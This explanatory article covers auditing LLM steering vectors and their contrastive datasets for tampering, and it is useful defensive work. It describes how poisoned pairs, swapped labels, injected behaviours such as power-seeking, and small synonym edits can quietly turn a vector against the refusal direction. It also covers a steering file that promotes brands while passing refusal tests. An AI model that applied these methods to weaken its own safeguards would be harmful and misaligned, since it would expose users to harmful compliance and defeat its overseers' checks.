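# Auditing steering vectors and their contrastive datasets for tampering

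## How steering vectors are made and where they can be altered

A steering vector is a list of numbers that developers add to a large language model's internal activations during text generation. This changes the model's behavior without changing its weights. Developers use steering vectors to make a model less sycophantic, switch the language or layout of its answers, or make it more or less likely to refuse requests. They usually compute the vector from a contrastive dataset, a collection of text pairs in which one text shows a chosen trait and the other does not.

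Anyone who alters the contrastive pairs, the vector or its settings can change the model's behaviour, and inspecting the weights will not reveal the tampering. An auditor wants to know whether the vector produces its declared trait (the behaviour named in its description) and whether it also causes a hidden shift (a change in some other behaviour that the description omits).

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

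A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is 1,600 long in the older model GPT-2 XL. The model's layers then revise these vectors, one layer after another. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

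Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, works on each token separately. Both add their output to the activation instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, an idea that a Bau Lab course page traces to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Steering depends on this arrangement because a vector added at layer 13 becomes part of the total that every later layer takes as input.

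### From contrastive pairs to a vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced an early method that subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds, which reduces the noise from any one pair. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) has since become the standard method.

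Their pairs are multiple-choice questions. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang; the text that shows the trait (here corrigibility, or acceptance of correction) ends with the letter for "yes", and its partner ends with the letter for "no". Everything else in the two texts is identical. The developer runs the model on both, records the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer, and subtracts. For pair $k$, with $x_k^+$ the text that shows the trait and $x_k^-$ the text that does not, the pair difference $d_k$ and the steering vector $v$ at layer $\ell$ are

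$$d_k = h_\ell(x_k^+) - h_\ell(x_k^-), \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} d_k$$

where $h_\ell$ is the recorded activation and $N$ the number of pairs. Averaging all the activations with the trait, averaging all those without it, and subtracting the second mean from the first gives the same answer. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, describe the method in this form, as a difference of means.

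The formula does not specify which layer to use. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer by adding and subtracting its vector and measuring the effect on 50 questions they had kept out of the dataset. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours.

It also leaves open which token's activation to record. Many developers use the last token because, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, attention lets it carry information from all the text before it. This choice is usually reported as a minor detail, but it can substantially change how well a vector works. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied only the source text and the token position. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that requests the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average,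 compared with 22% for vectors from the last token of an answer that already displays it. When the source text contained both prompt and answer, averaging over all tokens (43%) worked better than using the last token (25%). An auditor who wants to rebuild a vector needs a record of these choices.

At inference, software adds the vector to the activations at the chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

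The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Panickssery and colleagues found that a strength of +1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and −1 lowered it to 0.45. Large strengths made the text worse.

A steering strength means little on its own. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that developers conventionally report it in raw activation units, although activations grow longer as models get bigger. To reduce sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Panickssery and colleagues used a strength of −2 at layer 13. An example for the same model and trait in IBM's open-source steering library (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, *AI Steerability 360*, 2026) uses −10 at layer 15. Nobody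 can compare the two strengths without knowing each vector's length and whether the software first rescales it to length one, which the library offers as an option.

Developers also differ on which tokens receive the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt, while Arditi and colleagues add it at every position. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, add it only while the model processes the prompt. When they also added it at every generation step, keeping the strength at 2, their Llama model fell into repetitive loops.

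### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose the declared trait is answering in bullet points, and three contrastive pairs give these activations:

| Pair | With the trait | Without the trait | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3) | (1, 2) | (5, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (7, 4) | (3, 4) | (4, 0) |

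The steering vector is the mean of the last column, $v = (4, 0)$. Pairs 1 and 2 differ in the second coordinate, and averaging cancels the difference. At strength 0.5, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (3, 2).

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so $\|v\| = \sqrt{4^2 + 0^2} = 4$. Length and steering strength together determine how far the activation moves.

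Now let a second file arrive for the same trait, model and layer, containing $w = (4, -3)$. If the auditor trusts the three pairs above, $v$ can serve as a clean reference, a steering vector built from trusted data against which to compare the new one. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{16 + 9} = 5$. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors agree in direction, whatever their lengths. It divides their dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add) by the product of the lengths:

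$$\cos(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{4 \cdot 4 + (-3)\cdot 0}{5 \cdot 4} = 0.8$$

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions.

The projection of $w$ onto $v$ is the part of $w$ that lies along $v$. Its signed length is $w \cdot v / \|v\| = 16/4 = 4$, so the projection is (4, 0) and the remainder of $w$ is (0, −3). In this toy model, $w$ increases bullet points exactly as much as $v$ does, so $w$ would pass a test that only counted bullet points. The remainder has some other effect, which such a test does not measure.

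Different datasets can also produce the same vector. Pair differences of (5, 1), (3, −1) and (4, −9) average to (4, −3), with the third pair far out of line. Pair differences of (5, −2), (3, −4) and (4, −3) have the same average, but every pair has moved a little and none stands out. Someone who has only the vector cannot tell which of these datasets produced it.

### The refusal direction

Auditors care about one other direction in particular. The refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean activation on harmless ones:

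$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} h_\ell(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} h_\ell(p)$$

where $H$ is a set of harmful prompts and $S$ a set of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 prompts of each kind, at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction. From these candidates they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts while disturbing other behaviour least. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it from the activations stopped the model refusing harmful ones.

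When $r$ is defined as harmful minus harmless, a steering vector with a negative cosine to $r$ points towards less refusal. Suppose $r = (0, 2)$ in the worked example. The clean reference then has a cosine of 0 with $r$, while the suspect vector has $\cos(w, r) = -6/(5 \cdot 2) = -0.6$ and a projection onto $r$ with signed length −3. The unexplained remainder of $w$ would therefore push the model away from refusal.

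Papers differ in the order of subtraction and in the prompts they contrast. Aidakhmetov and colleagues use the opposite order, harmless minus harmful, so the −0.6 above would be +0.6 in their notation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, which gives a related but different quantity. An auditor should check both the order and the prompts before comparing a cosine with a published figure.

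Later work complicates the idea that refusal is a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. Token position also matters. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and a separate one for refusal just after it. The single direction is arguably best treated as a useful proxy. A strongly negative cosine with it is a warning, but a cosine near zero does not prove that refusal is intact.

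### Who shares steering vectors

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so its users are mostly people who run open-weight models themselves and the laboratories that own closed ones. Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe a small but working market in ready-made vectors. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on personal computers, loads a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts vectors for Llama 3, Mistral Large and other models, and Goodfire sells steering as a service. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) supplies a fast steering framework with precomputed vectors for eight areas of application, including safety, which covers control of refusal.

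Published steering vectors are not always documented. schnapper79's *control_vectors* on Hugging Face provided a vector file without a model card, the page that would normally describe its origin and purpose. It had 90 downloads in a month, according to the site.

Laboratories use steering to test models. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes how Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, partly with contrastive pairs, so that it would less often mention that it might be in a test. Everyday use remains modest. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Goedecke argues that a prompt usually achieves the same result more easily, but he also points to DwarfStar 4, a program with built-in steering that runs one capable open model locally.

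### What an auditor may receive

Someone who shares a steering vector may provide only its numbers or bundle them with other parts. Each part below can change independently.

| Part | What a change to it does | Who could make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pair texts | Moves the pair differences, and with them the vector's direction and length | The writer of the texts, the operator of a program that generates them, anyone who can edit the dataset |
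| Labels (which text shows the trait) | Makes a swapped pair pull against the rest | Annotators, the author of a labelling script, later editors |
| Vector file | Substitutes any direction or length and leaves the pairs untouched | The person who computed or uploaded it, anyone with control of the account or the hosting site |
| Layer and token positions | Applies the same numbers at a different stage of the computation | The author of the settings file, the person who deploys the vector |
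| Steering strength | Weakens or exaggerates the effect; a minus sign reverses it | The author of the settings file, the person who deploys the vector |
| Loading code | Changes when the vector acts and how the software rescales it, or brings in a second vector | Maintainers of the steering library and of the packages it relies on, the person who deploys the vector |

Some bundles could also include a certificate that the vector was computed from the texts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues stress that recomputing the vector exposes a substituted file but does not expose altered texts, because it reproduces the altered vector. The loading code deserves more attention than its place at the bottom of the table implies, because the framework of Xu and colleagues can restrict a vector to particular tokens and combine several vectors in one run. A correct vector file therefore does not establish what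 reaches the model.

### Tampering and honest error

Steering data can be bad without anyone tampering with it. Anderson and colleagues point out that programs generate many steering examples and may do it badly, that flipped labels are common, and that datasets go out of date. They add that developers have not always reviewed or protected these datasets carefully. Swapping the labels of pair 3 in the worked example, whether by mistake or on purpose, changes its difference to (−4, 0) and shrinks the steering vector from (4, 0) to about (1.33, 0) without changing its direction.

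Well-made contrastive pairs can also produce vectors that behave unexpectedly. Panickssery and colleagues found that, in the multiple-choice format, activations always separate by answer letter, whatever the trait. If answer A always showed the trait, the vector would encode a preference for A along with the trait. Their sycophancy vector failed to raise sycophancy on the multiple-choice test in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the score went from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with it. An auditor who saw this result from a downloaded vector might mistake it for tampering.

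Hidden shifts also occur without any tampering. Li, Fastowski and colleagues built vectors with the ordinary CAA recipe in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). They measured the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out (many papers call it the attack success rate). In one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards a trait labelled self-awareness raised this rate from 4% to 42%.

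The first checks look the same in all these cases because they measure texts, numbers and outputs, which don't record anyone's intention. *SteerCheck* (2026) makes a similar point about behaviour: a change in the steered model may come from the intended concept, from a direction that is broadly disruptive, or from a flaw in how the developer built the vector. The distinction hardly matters when deciding whether to deploy, since a vector that suppresses refusal is unsafe whoever caused it. A clean reference vector helps in finding the cause. If it shows the same hidden shift, the shift probably comes with the trait or the recipe, and tampering isn't needed to explain it. If it doesn't, the two vectors differ somewhere in their pairs, files or settings, and the auditor can check the edit history of those parts for who changed them and why.

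## What different kinds of tampering change

Contrastive datasets go wrong in four main ways. Random text may replace some of the pairs, some labels may be swapped, some pairs may show a different behaviour, or many pairs may contain small wording edits. Each fault has a different effect on the mean pair difference, and therefore on the steering vector's direction and length and the steered model's behaviour.

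Most of the measurements come from two experiments. Anderson and colleagues tested tampering with random text, swapped labels, and pairs meant for another behaviour. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested small wording edits. These edits were the most harmful and the least visible.

### The corruption experiments

Anderson and colleagues used three chat models: a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, and Mistral and OLMo models with 7 billion each. They tested six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets: coordinating with other AI systems, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, showing a survival instinct and resisting correction. They built each steering vector from 800 of a dataset's 1,000 contrastive pairs and used the other 200 as test questions. This is a realistic size. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, by one of the co-authors, describes three datasets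 for steering tone and length that hold between 994 and 1,059 pairs each.

The experimenters corrupted a set percentage of the training pairs, up to 40%, then computed the vector in the usual way and steered the model with it. They repeated each test three times, corrupting different pairs each time. They scored the results using logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For each test question, they subtracted the logit of the answer without the trait from the logit of the answer with it, then averaged the differences over the questions.

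In these experiments, each model and behaviour had one steering strength, which was chosen with the clean vector and kept fixed for every corrupted version. A vector shortened by corruption therefore steered the model less and produced weaker behaviour. A developer who retuned the strength for each vector would have seen smaller effects from the corruption.

Steering mostly withstood all three kinds of corruption when they affected up to 10 to 20% of the pairs. Above that level, some kinds changed the steering greatly. Anderson and colleagues repeated part of the work with 8,068 training pairs and found much the same effects, with less variation between runs. A larger dataset gives no protection if the corrupted share stays the same. The researchers also chose behaviours whose clean vectors steered well, so a weak vector may withstand less corruption than these figures suggest.

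A preliminary test by Anderson and colleagues helps to explain the tolerance. They placed artificial outliers directly among the activations, as 30% of the data, to turn the steering vector by a chosen angle in a random direction. Steering weakened unevenly as the angle grew, and for some behaviours a turn improved the average score. They concluded that a cone of directions around the clean vector produces the trait. An untampered dataset can therefore contain some errors and still give a working vector, but a tampered vector can also turn away from the clean direction and still produce its declared trait.

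### Random text and swapped labels

Anderson and colleagues generated random sentences character by character, matching their token lengths to the real data. This random text had little effect on steering for most models and behaviours. The tampered vector's cosine similarity with the clean vector hardly changed, but its projection onto the clean vector shrank.

Pairs of random texts do not differ in the trait, so their differences point in no consistent direction and average out to roughly zero. They still count in the number of pairs that the sum is divided by, so if they make up 30% of the dataset, the vector keeps its direction and about 70% of its length.

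A swapped pair does more damage because its difference enters the average with the wrong sign. It withdraws its own support and cancels that of a correct pair. If a share $p$ of otherwise typical pairs has swapped labels, the clean vector $v$ becomes

$$v' = (1-p)\,v + p\,(-v) = (1-2p)\,v$$

In an illustrative calculation, swapping 20% of the labels shortens the vector to 0.6 of its clean length without changing its direction. Swapping 40% shortens it to 0.2, swapping 50% reduces it to zero, and swapping more than that reverses its direction. Random text would have to fill 40% of the dataset to shorten the vector as much as swapping 20% of the labels does. The measurements fit this pattern, as swapped labels clearly weakened most behaviours once they passed 20%, much more by shortening the vector than by turning it.

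The calculation assumes that the swapped pairs resemble the rest, which may not be true in a very small dataset. In the three-pair worked example, one honest labelling mistake that swapped pair 1 could change the mean from (4, 0) to about (0.67, −0.67), turning it by 45 degrees.

Lost length is also easy to repair. A vector at 0.6 of its proper length steers normally once someone multiplies the steering strength by about 1.67, and Anderson and colleagues note that a system that tunes the strength would be almost immune to swapped labels. Software that rescales every vector to length one also corrects the lost length, but an auditor who receives only the rescaled file cannot see that the original mean was short and has to recompute the mean from the pairs.

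### Pairs for another behaviour

Pairs that show some other behaviour can cause a hidden shift, because their differences do not average to zero and do not lie along the declared trait. Anderson and colleagues replaced part of the dataset for each of the six behaviours with pairs from each of the other five. The outcome depended on how the two behaviours were related, which they measured by the cosine between the two clean vectors. They called two behaviours correlated if their vectors pointed in similar directions and anticorrelated if they pointed in roughly opposite directions.

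In the Llama model, the steering vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for resisting correction have a cosine of −0.67. Adding pairs about resisting correction to the coordination dataset weakened the declared trait and increased the injected behaviour. Adding power-seeking pairs to the dataset for resisting correction (cosine −0.57) had the same effect.

Correlated behaviours gave smaller and less regular changes. Coordination and power-seeking have a cosine similarity of 0.80, and power-seeking and wealth-seeking 0.77. In several such cases, the injected pairs strengthened the declared trait. Anderson and colleagues suggest this may be because the vector generalised better from a set of related concepts. The injected behaviour still rose clearly, but a user who checked only the declared trait might conclude that the altered dataset was better.

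Vectors of equal length show why the relation matters so much. Let $c$ be the clean vector and $u$ the vector for the injected behaviour, both of length one, with cosine $\rho$ between them. If a share $p$ of the pairs is injected, then

$$v' = (1-p)\,c + p\,u, \qquad \|v'\| = \sqrt{(1-p)^2 + p^2 + 2p(1-p)\rho}, \qquad \cos(v', c) = \frac{(1-p) + p\rho}{\|v'\|}$$

If 30% of the pairs are injected and their direction has a cosine of −0.67 with the clean vector, the resulting vector's length is $\sqrt{0.49 + 0.09 - 0.28} \approx 0.55$ and its cosine with the clean vector is $0.50/0.55 \approx 0.91$. The table shows this and other cases, all of them illustrative calculations, not measurements. Its last column gives the signed length of the vector's projection onto the injected behaviour, before and after the change.

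| Altered pairs | Cosine with the clean vector | Length (clean = 1) | Projection onto the injected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random text | 1.00 | 0.80 | none injected |
| 20% swapped labels | 1.00 | 0.60 | none injected |
| 30% injected, cosine −0.67 | 0.91 | 0.55 | −0.67 → −0.17 |
| 30% injected, cosine 0 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0 → 0.30 |
| 30% injected, cosine 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

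When the behaviours are anticorrelated, the vector turns by about 24 degrees and loses nearly half its length, so both measurements reveal the change if a clean reference exists. The last column shows that the clean vector strongly suppresses the injected behaviour and the altered vector suppresses it much less. The behaviour therefore rises compared with clean steering, although the altered vector still points slightly away from it. In this calculation, the vector would point towards the behaviour only if the injected share passed about 40%.

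When the injected behaviour is correlated with the intended one, the altered vector is nearly indistinguishable from the clean vector. But the clean vector already promoted the injected behaviour, so tampering had less to change. Injecting an unrelated behaviour is arguably more worrying, because the clean vector has no effect on that behaviour and the altered vector does.

Real pair differences vary in length, so an injected behaviour with long differences counts for more than its share of the pairs. The measured vectors still behaved in the same general way. Injected pairs consistently turned the steering vector towards the injected behaviour, unlike random text and swapped labels. A robust mean, an average that changes little when a minority of points are bad, repaired much of the damage in most experiments but was unreliable for correlated behaviours.

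The results sometimes differed across the three models. When Anderson and colleagues put pairs about resisting correction into the coordination dataset, the Mistral and OLMo models lost the declared trait much as the Llama model did, but they did not show more of the injected behaviour. Anderson and colleagues report that such differences occurred in a minority of cases, and suspect that models differ in the range of directions that steer them effectively. An auditor who finds no hidden shift in one model therefore has only weak grounds for approving the same pairs for another.

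The corrupted vectors changed scores very little on TinyMMLU, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions across many subjects, so a test of general ability would have missed the problem. For the behaviour itself, counting how often the model chose the answer with the trait gave similar results to measuring the logits. Another language model's ratings of free-form answers were noisier but followed the same broad pattern.

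A dataset can also lean towards something other than the intended concept even if nobody has added a wrong pair. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench and sorted the example instructions into five topic groups. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. Their basic vector was the mean activation for a concept minus the average of the means for all concepts.

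In the skewed dataset, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction of the over-represented topic. Its steering score, which combines concept, fluency and instruction-following on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic component, the score recovered to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic had caused the loss. Contrastive pairs that share a prompt cancel much of this kind of skew because both texts are about the same thing, but they don't cancel consistent differences between the two texts, such as answers with the trait always being longer or formatted differently.

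### Small wording edits across many pairs

Random text, swapped labels and injected pairs all leave a group of bad pairs beside a group of good ones. Wording edits can instead shift every pair a little without making any of them stand out, as in the last dataset of the worked example. The tolerance of 10 to 20% that Anderson and colleagues measured does not show that such edits are harmless, because it refers to the share of bad pairs, and small edits can affect most of the dataset.

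Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on two open-weight chat models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They used four harmless traits that software can check automatically: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lower case and using bold text. For each of the eight combinations of model and trait, they used 20 contrastive pairs and compared a clean vector with altered vectors from three separate runs, at the same layer and steering strength.

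Most of the edits replaced a word with a near-synonym. They changed an average of about three tokens in each of a dataset's 40 texts, or about 6% of the tokens that were open to editing. A few substitutions read oddly, but most altered texts looked like ordinary paraphrases, and a language model that screened them for harmful or doctored content flagged fewer than 2%.

The altered steering vectors pointed partly against the refusal direction. Their average cosines with it were between −0.22 and −0.59, while the clean vectors' cosines were within 0.10 of zero.

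Tests of untampered vectors show why a negative cosine of this size is a warning. Li and colleagues compared each ordinary steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction to the change in harmful compliance as they raised the steering strength. In five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.92 or stronger, so vectors that opposed refusal more also raised harmful compliance more. These tests added a simple jailbreak to each harmful request. Without one, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points.

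Aidakhmetov and colleagues used no jailbreak, but their altered vectors still had a large effect. On 100 harmful requests, the average harmful compliance rate ranged from 20% to 55% across the eight combinations, which was 19 to 51 percentage points higher than with the clean vector at the same strength. The largest increase came from the lower-case vector in the Llama model, where the rate rose from 4% to 55%. The clean vector's rate stayed below 11% in seven of the eight combinations, so steering alone does not explain the result.

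Three language models judged the answers by majority vote and were told to count looping or incoherent text as safe. All three agreed on 96% of the answers, so the choice of judge can hardly explain increases this large. For each combination, the reported rate comes from the whole-number steering strength between 2 and 4 at which the altered vector did the most harm while its ordinary behaviour remained plausible. The rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to what a user would see at an arbitrary strength.

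The cosine only roughly predicted the harm. In Llama, the bold-text vector turned slightly further from refusal than the lower-case vector but raised harmful compliance by 44 points, compared with 51 for the lower-case vector. The Spanish vector in Llama and the bold-text vector in Gemma turned by similar amounts (0.35 and 0.37) and raised harmful compliance by 19 and 25 points respectively. Aidakhmetov and colleagues attribute such differences to the models' safety margins and the chosen steering strengths.

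Meanwhile, the declared trait hardly changed. On harmless prompts, the share of answers that showed it stayed within 7 percentage points of the clean vector's share in six of the eight combinations. In the other two, it rose by 11 points (Spanish in Gemma) and 8 points (lower case in Llama). A user who tried either of those two vectors on everyday questions would have thought it slightly better than the original.

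Vector length was also a weak sign of tampering. In seven of the eight combinations, the altered vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. The exception, bold text in Llama, was 1.78 times as long, mainly because its clean vector was unusually short. The altered vector's length was normal for that model, so it would not have alerted an auditor who had no clean vector for comparison. The fluency of harmless answers, measured by how well another language model could predict them, also stayed in its usual range.

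When a vector turns without changing length, its component along its original direction shrinks. If the clean vector is at a right angle to the refusal direction and the altered vector has a cosine of −0.59 with refusal, the cosine between the clean and altered vectors can be at most $\sqrt{1 - 0.59^2} \approx 0.81$. At −0.22 the limit is 0.98. These limits are also illustrative calculations, and they overlap with the table's values of 0.91 and 0.98 for injected pairs. The angle from the clean vector measures only how far a vector has turned, so an auditor also has to know which direction it has turned towards.

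Two of the altered vectors also increased harmful compliance when Aidakhmetov and colleagues added them at every generation step instead of only during the prompt, at lower strengths that kept the text coherent. Harmful compliance was 43% with the altered Spanish vector in Gemma, compared with 2% with the clean one, and 40% with the altered lower-case vector in Llama, compared with 6% with the clean one.

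One of the eight combinations, the lower-case trait in Gemma, provides little evidence about stealth. Even the clean vector produced the trait in only 14% of answers, and it already had a harmful compliance rate of 25%. A careful user who ran a basic test of the declared trait would have rejected the vector whether or not it had been tampered with.

The datasets were also much smaller than the thousand or so pairs in Anderson and colleagues' tests. Adding pairs would not necessarily help, because averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair and keeps those that every pair shares. This work did not test whether light edits could move a vector from a thousand pairs as far, or whether a vector altered for one model would affect another.

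Neither model had more than 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would be at least as sensitive. In the Qwen family, the effect of a given cosine on harmful compliance grew steadily from 7 to 32 billion parameters, though the smallest Qwen model they tested, with 3 billion, showed no clear relation between the two. The Gemma model was smaller still and clearly vulnerable to the altered vectors, so size alone does not determine how vulnerable a model is.

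Aidakhmetov and colleagues aimed every edit at refusal, so a defender knows which direction to check. Removing the refusal component from the altered vectors undid most of the increase in harmful compliance. They did not test whether similar edits could cause other hidden shifts, such as towards power-seeking or resistance to correction. Anderson and colleagues caused such shifts by injecting whole pairs, which are easier to find.

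## Checking where the files came from

An audit starts by checking who made the files, whether anyone has changed them since, and whether the vector comes from the pairs supplied with it. These checks take little effort and leave little room for interpretation. They narrow down when a change happened and who could have made it, but they cannot show whether the original pairs were sound. Before running them, the auditor should check the vector file's format, because opening files in some formats can run code.

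### Files that can run code

A steering vector file needs to hold only a list of numbers and a few settings. Formats such as GGUF (which llama.cpp uses), JSON and safetensors store only this kind of data. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can also hold code that runs when the file loads.

An auditor can completely measure a steering file that contains only numbers, because ordinary steering software adds the same vector for every prompt. A file that runs code can change what the software does and may act only on some inputs, so measuring its numbers or testing it on a sample of prompts gives no assurance about other prompts. Some libraries, such as Lee's *activation_steering*, offer conditional steering, but the conditions are documented settings that an auditor can read.

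*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the danger with a file that was supposed to strengthen refusal. The file did strengthen it, and five models refused 96 to 100% of safety-related requests with the file loaded. But it also raised the share of consumer questions that the models answered by naming a chosen brand, from 4–60% to 62–100%, depending on the model and the brand. A test that measured only refusal would have rated the file highly.

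Hosting sites scan for such files, with limited success. On Hugging Face, the page for pyvene's *reft_chat7b_1k* marks one file as pickle, lists the four software components it loads, all ordinary parts of storing arrays, and labels it safe. Yan and colleagues argue that such scans can hardly stop code that runs during loading, so a clean scan is weak evidence of safety. It is safer to ask the publisher for a format that holds only numbers. If the publisher supplies the contrastive pairs, the auditor can also compute the vector from them without opening the downloaded file.

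### The audit of eight libraries

In the same paper, Yan and colleagues audited eight open-source steering libraries. They found no digital signatures and no hash verification in any of them, so none would notice if someone had replaced a vector file. All eight let a plug-in read and change activations at any layer, and all except llama.cpp also give it access to the computer's files. The paper's text adds that four "pickle-based" libraries allow a file to run any code when a user loads it. The paper's table gives these details:

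| Library | File format listed | Marked as running code on loading |
|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | pickle (.pt) | yes |
| pyreft | pickle, cloudpickle | yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON, pickle | yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF, JSON | yes |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON, PyTorch .pt | no |
| repeng | GGUF | no |
| llama.cpp control vectors | GGUF | no |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | no |

The marks do not fully match the text. EasySteer is marked although neither of its listed formats is pickle, while rotalabs-steer is unmarked although it uses .pt, which the table describes as pickle in the row for steering-vectors. Going by formats alone, four libraries qualify, with rotalabs-steer in place of EasySteer, so the total is probably right and one mark may be in the wrong row. Alternatively, EasySteer may be marked because of older code, since Xu and colleagues built its support for trained vectors by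 reworking pyreft. Both libraries would then qualify, and the total would be five.

The libraries' own documentation supports some of the entries and complicates others. Rotalabs' *Core Concepts* confirms that rotalabs-steer saves each vector as a .pt file beside a JSON file of metadata. In steering-vectors' *Source code for steering_vectors.steering_vector*, the class that represents a vector has no function for saving or loading, so the risk there depends on the format each user picks. Cooney's *vLLM-lens* shows users passing vectors inside a request to the model and does not describe a vector file. Yan and colleagues do not give the versions they examined, and PyTorch can load .pt files in a restricted mode that accepts little besides numbers. An auditor should therefore check the actual file and the command that loads it, whichever library is involved. Some newer tools, such as IBM's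 *vLLM Hook*, offer safetensors as an alternative to .pt.

The Python package index publishes SHA-256 hashes for steering-vectors' *Steering Vectors* and for *vLLM-lens*, with signed statements that link each package to a particular version of its source code. These let a user confirm that the steering software is genuine, but they do not cover the vector files that the user loads into it, which lack signatures.

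### Hashes and fixed versions

A hash is a short string that software computes from the contents of a file. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash. If the hash of a downloaded file matches one that somebody recorded earlier, the file has not changed since then, though it may already have been faulty.

The recorded hash has to come from somewhere other than the page that hosts the file, since anyone who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. The auditor should record a hash for each part of the bundle (pairs, vector, settings and loading code) and for the model, because the same pairs give a different vector on a different model.

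Fixing the version matters most for automatic downloads. The quick-start example from Rotalabs fetches a refusal vector from Hugging Face by repository and file name, without specifying a version. If someone uploaded a new file under that name, the same command could download the new file without warning. Hugging Face keeps past versions, each with its own identifier, so a user can request the one an auditor approved.

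### Signatures and official guidance

A digital signature links the hash to an identity by showing that whoever controls a particular account or key signed exactly these files. The signer may still be dishonest or incompetent, and may not have made the files.

Among current standards, the closest fit for a steering bundle is the model-signing format that OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, published with support from several technology companies. The publisher lists every file in a bundle with its hash and signs the whole list once. The list can include weights, configuration files and datasets in any format, so one signature can cover the contrastive pairs, the vector and the settings, and swapping any of them invalidates it. The format also reserves space for custom notes, which could eventually hold the layer and token position, but OpenSSF described support for these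 as still to come. Until then, a settings file in the same folder can record both.

Google (2025) described signing datasets as a future goal when it announced version 1.0 of the signing software in April 2025. But the software already signs whole folders, and a folder of text pairs is no harder to sign than a folder of weights.

The software verifies a bundle by checking the signature and then recomputing every file's hash, according to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*. The user has to state whose signature to expect, as the example command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. An auditor should get this identity directly from the publisher, because a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little. Signing through Sigstore, a free signing service, also adds an entry to a public log that nobody can edit, which helps to establish when a publisher released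 each version.

According to the *model-signing* documentation, a valid signature from a trusted identity is evidence that nobody tampered with a model after training. For a steering vector, the signature is evidence only that nobody tampered with the bundle after the publisher signed it, and most of the tampering described so far would happen earlier, while someone is writing or editing the pairs. Adoption is also uneven. NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle had built the format into their model collections by July 2025, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), but Yan and colleagues list unsigned vectors and unverified uploaders among the weaknesses of the platforms that share steering files.

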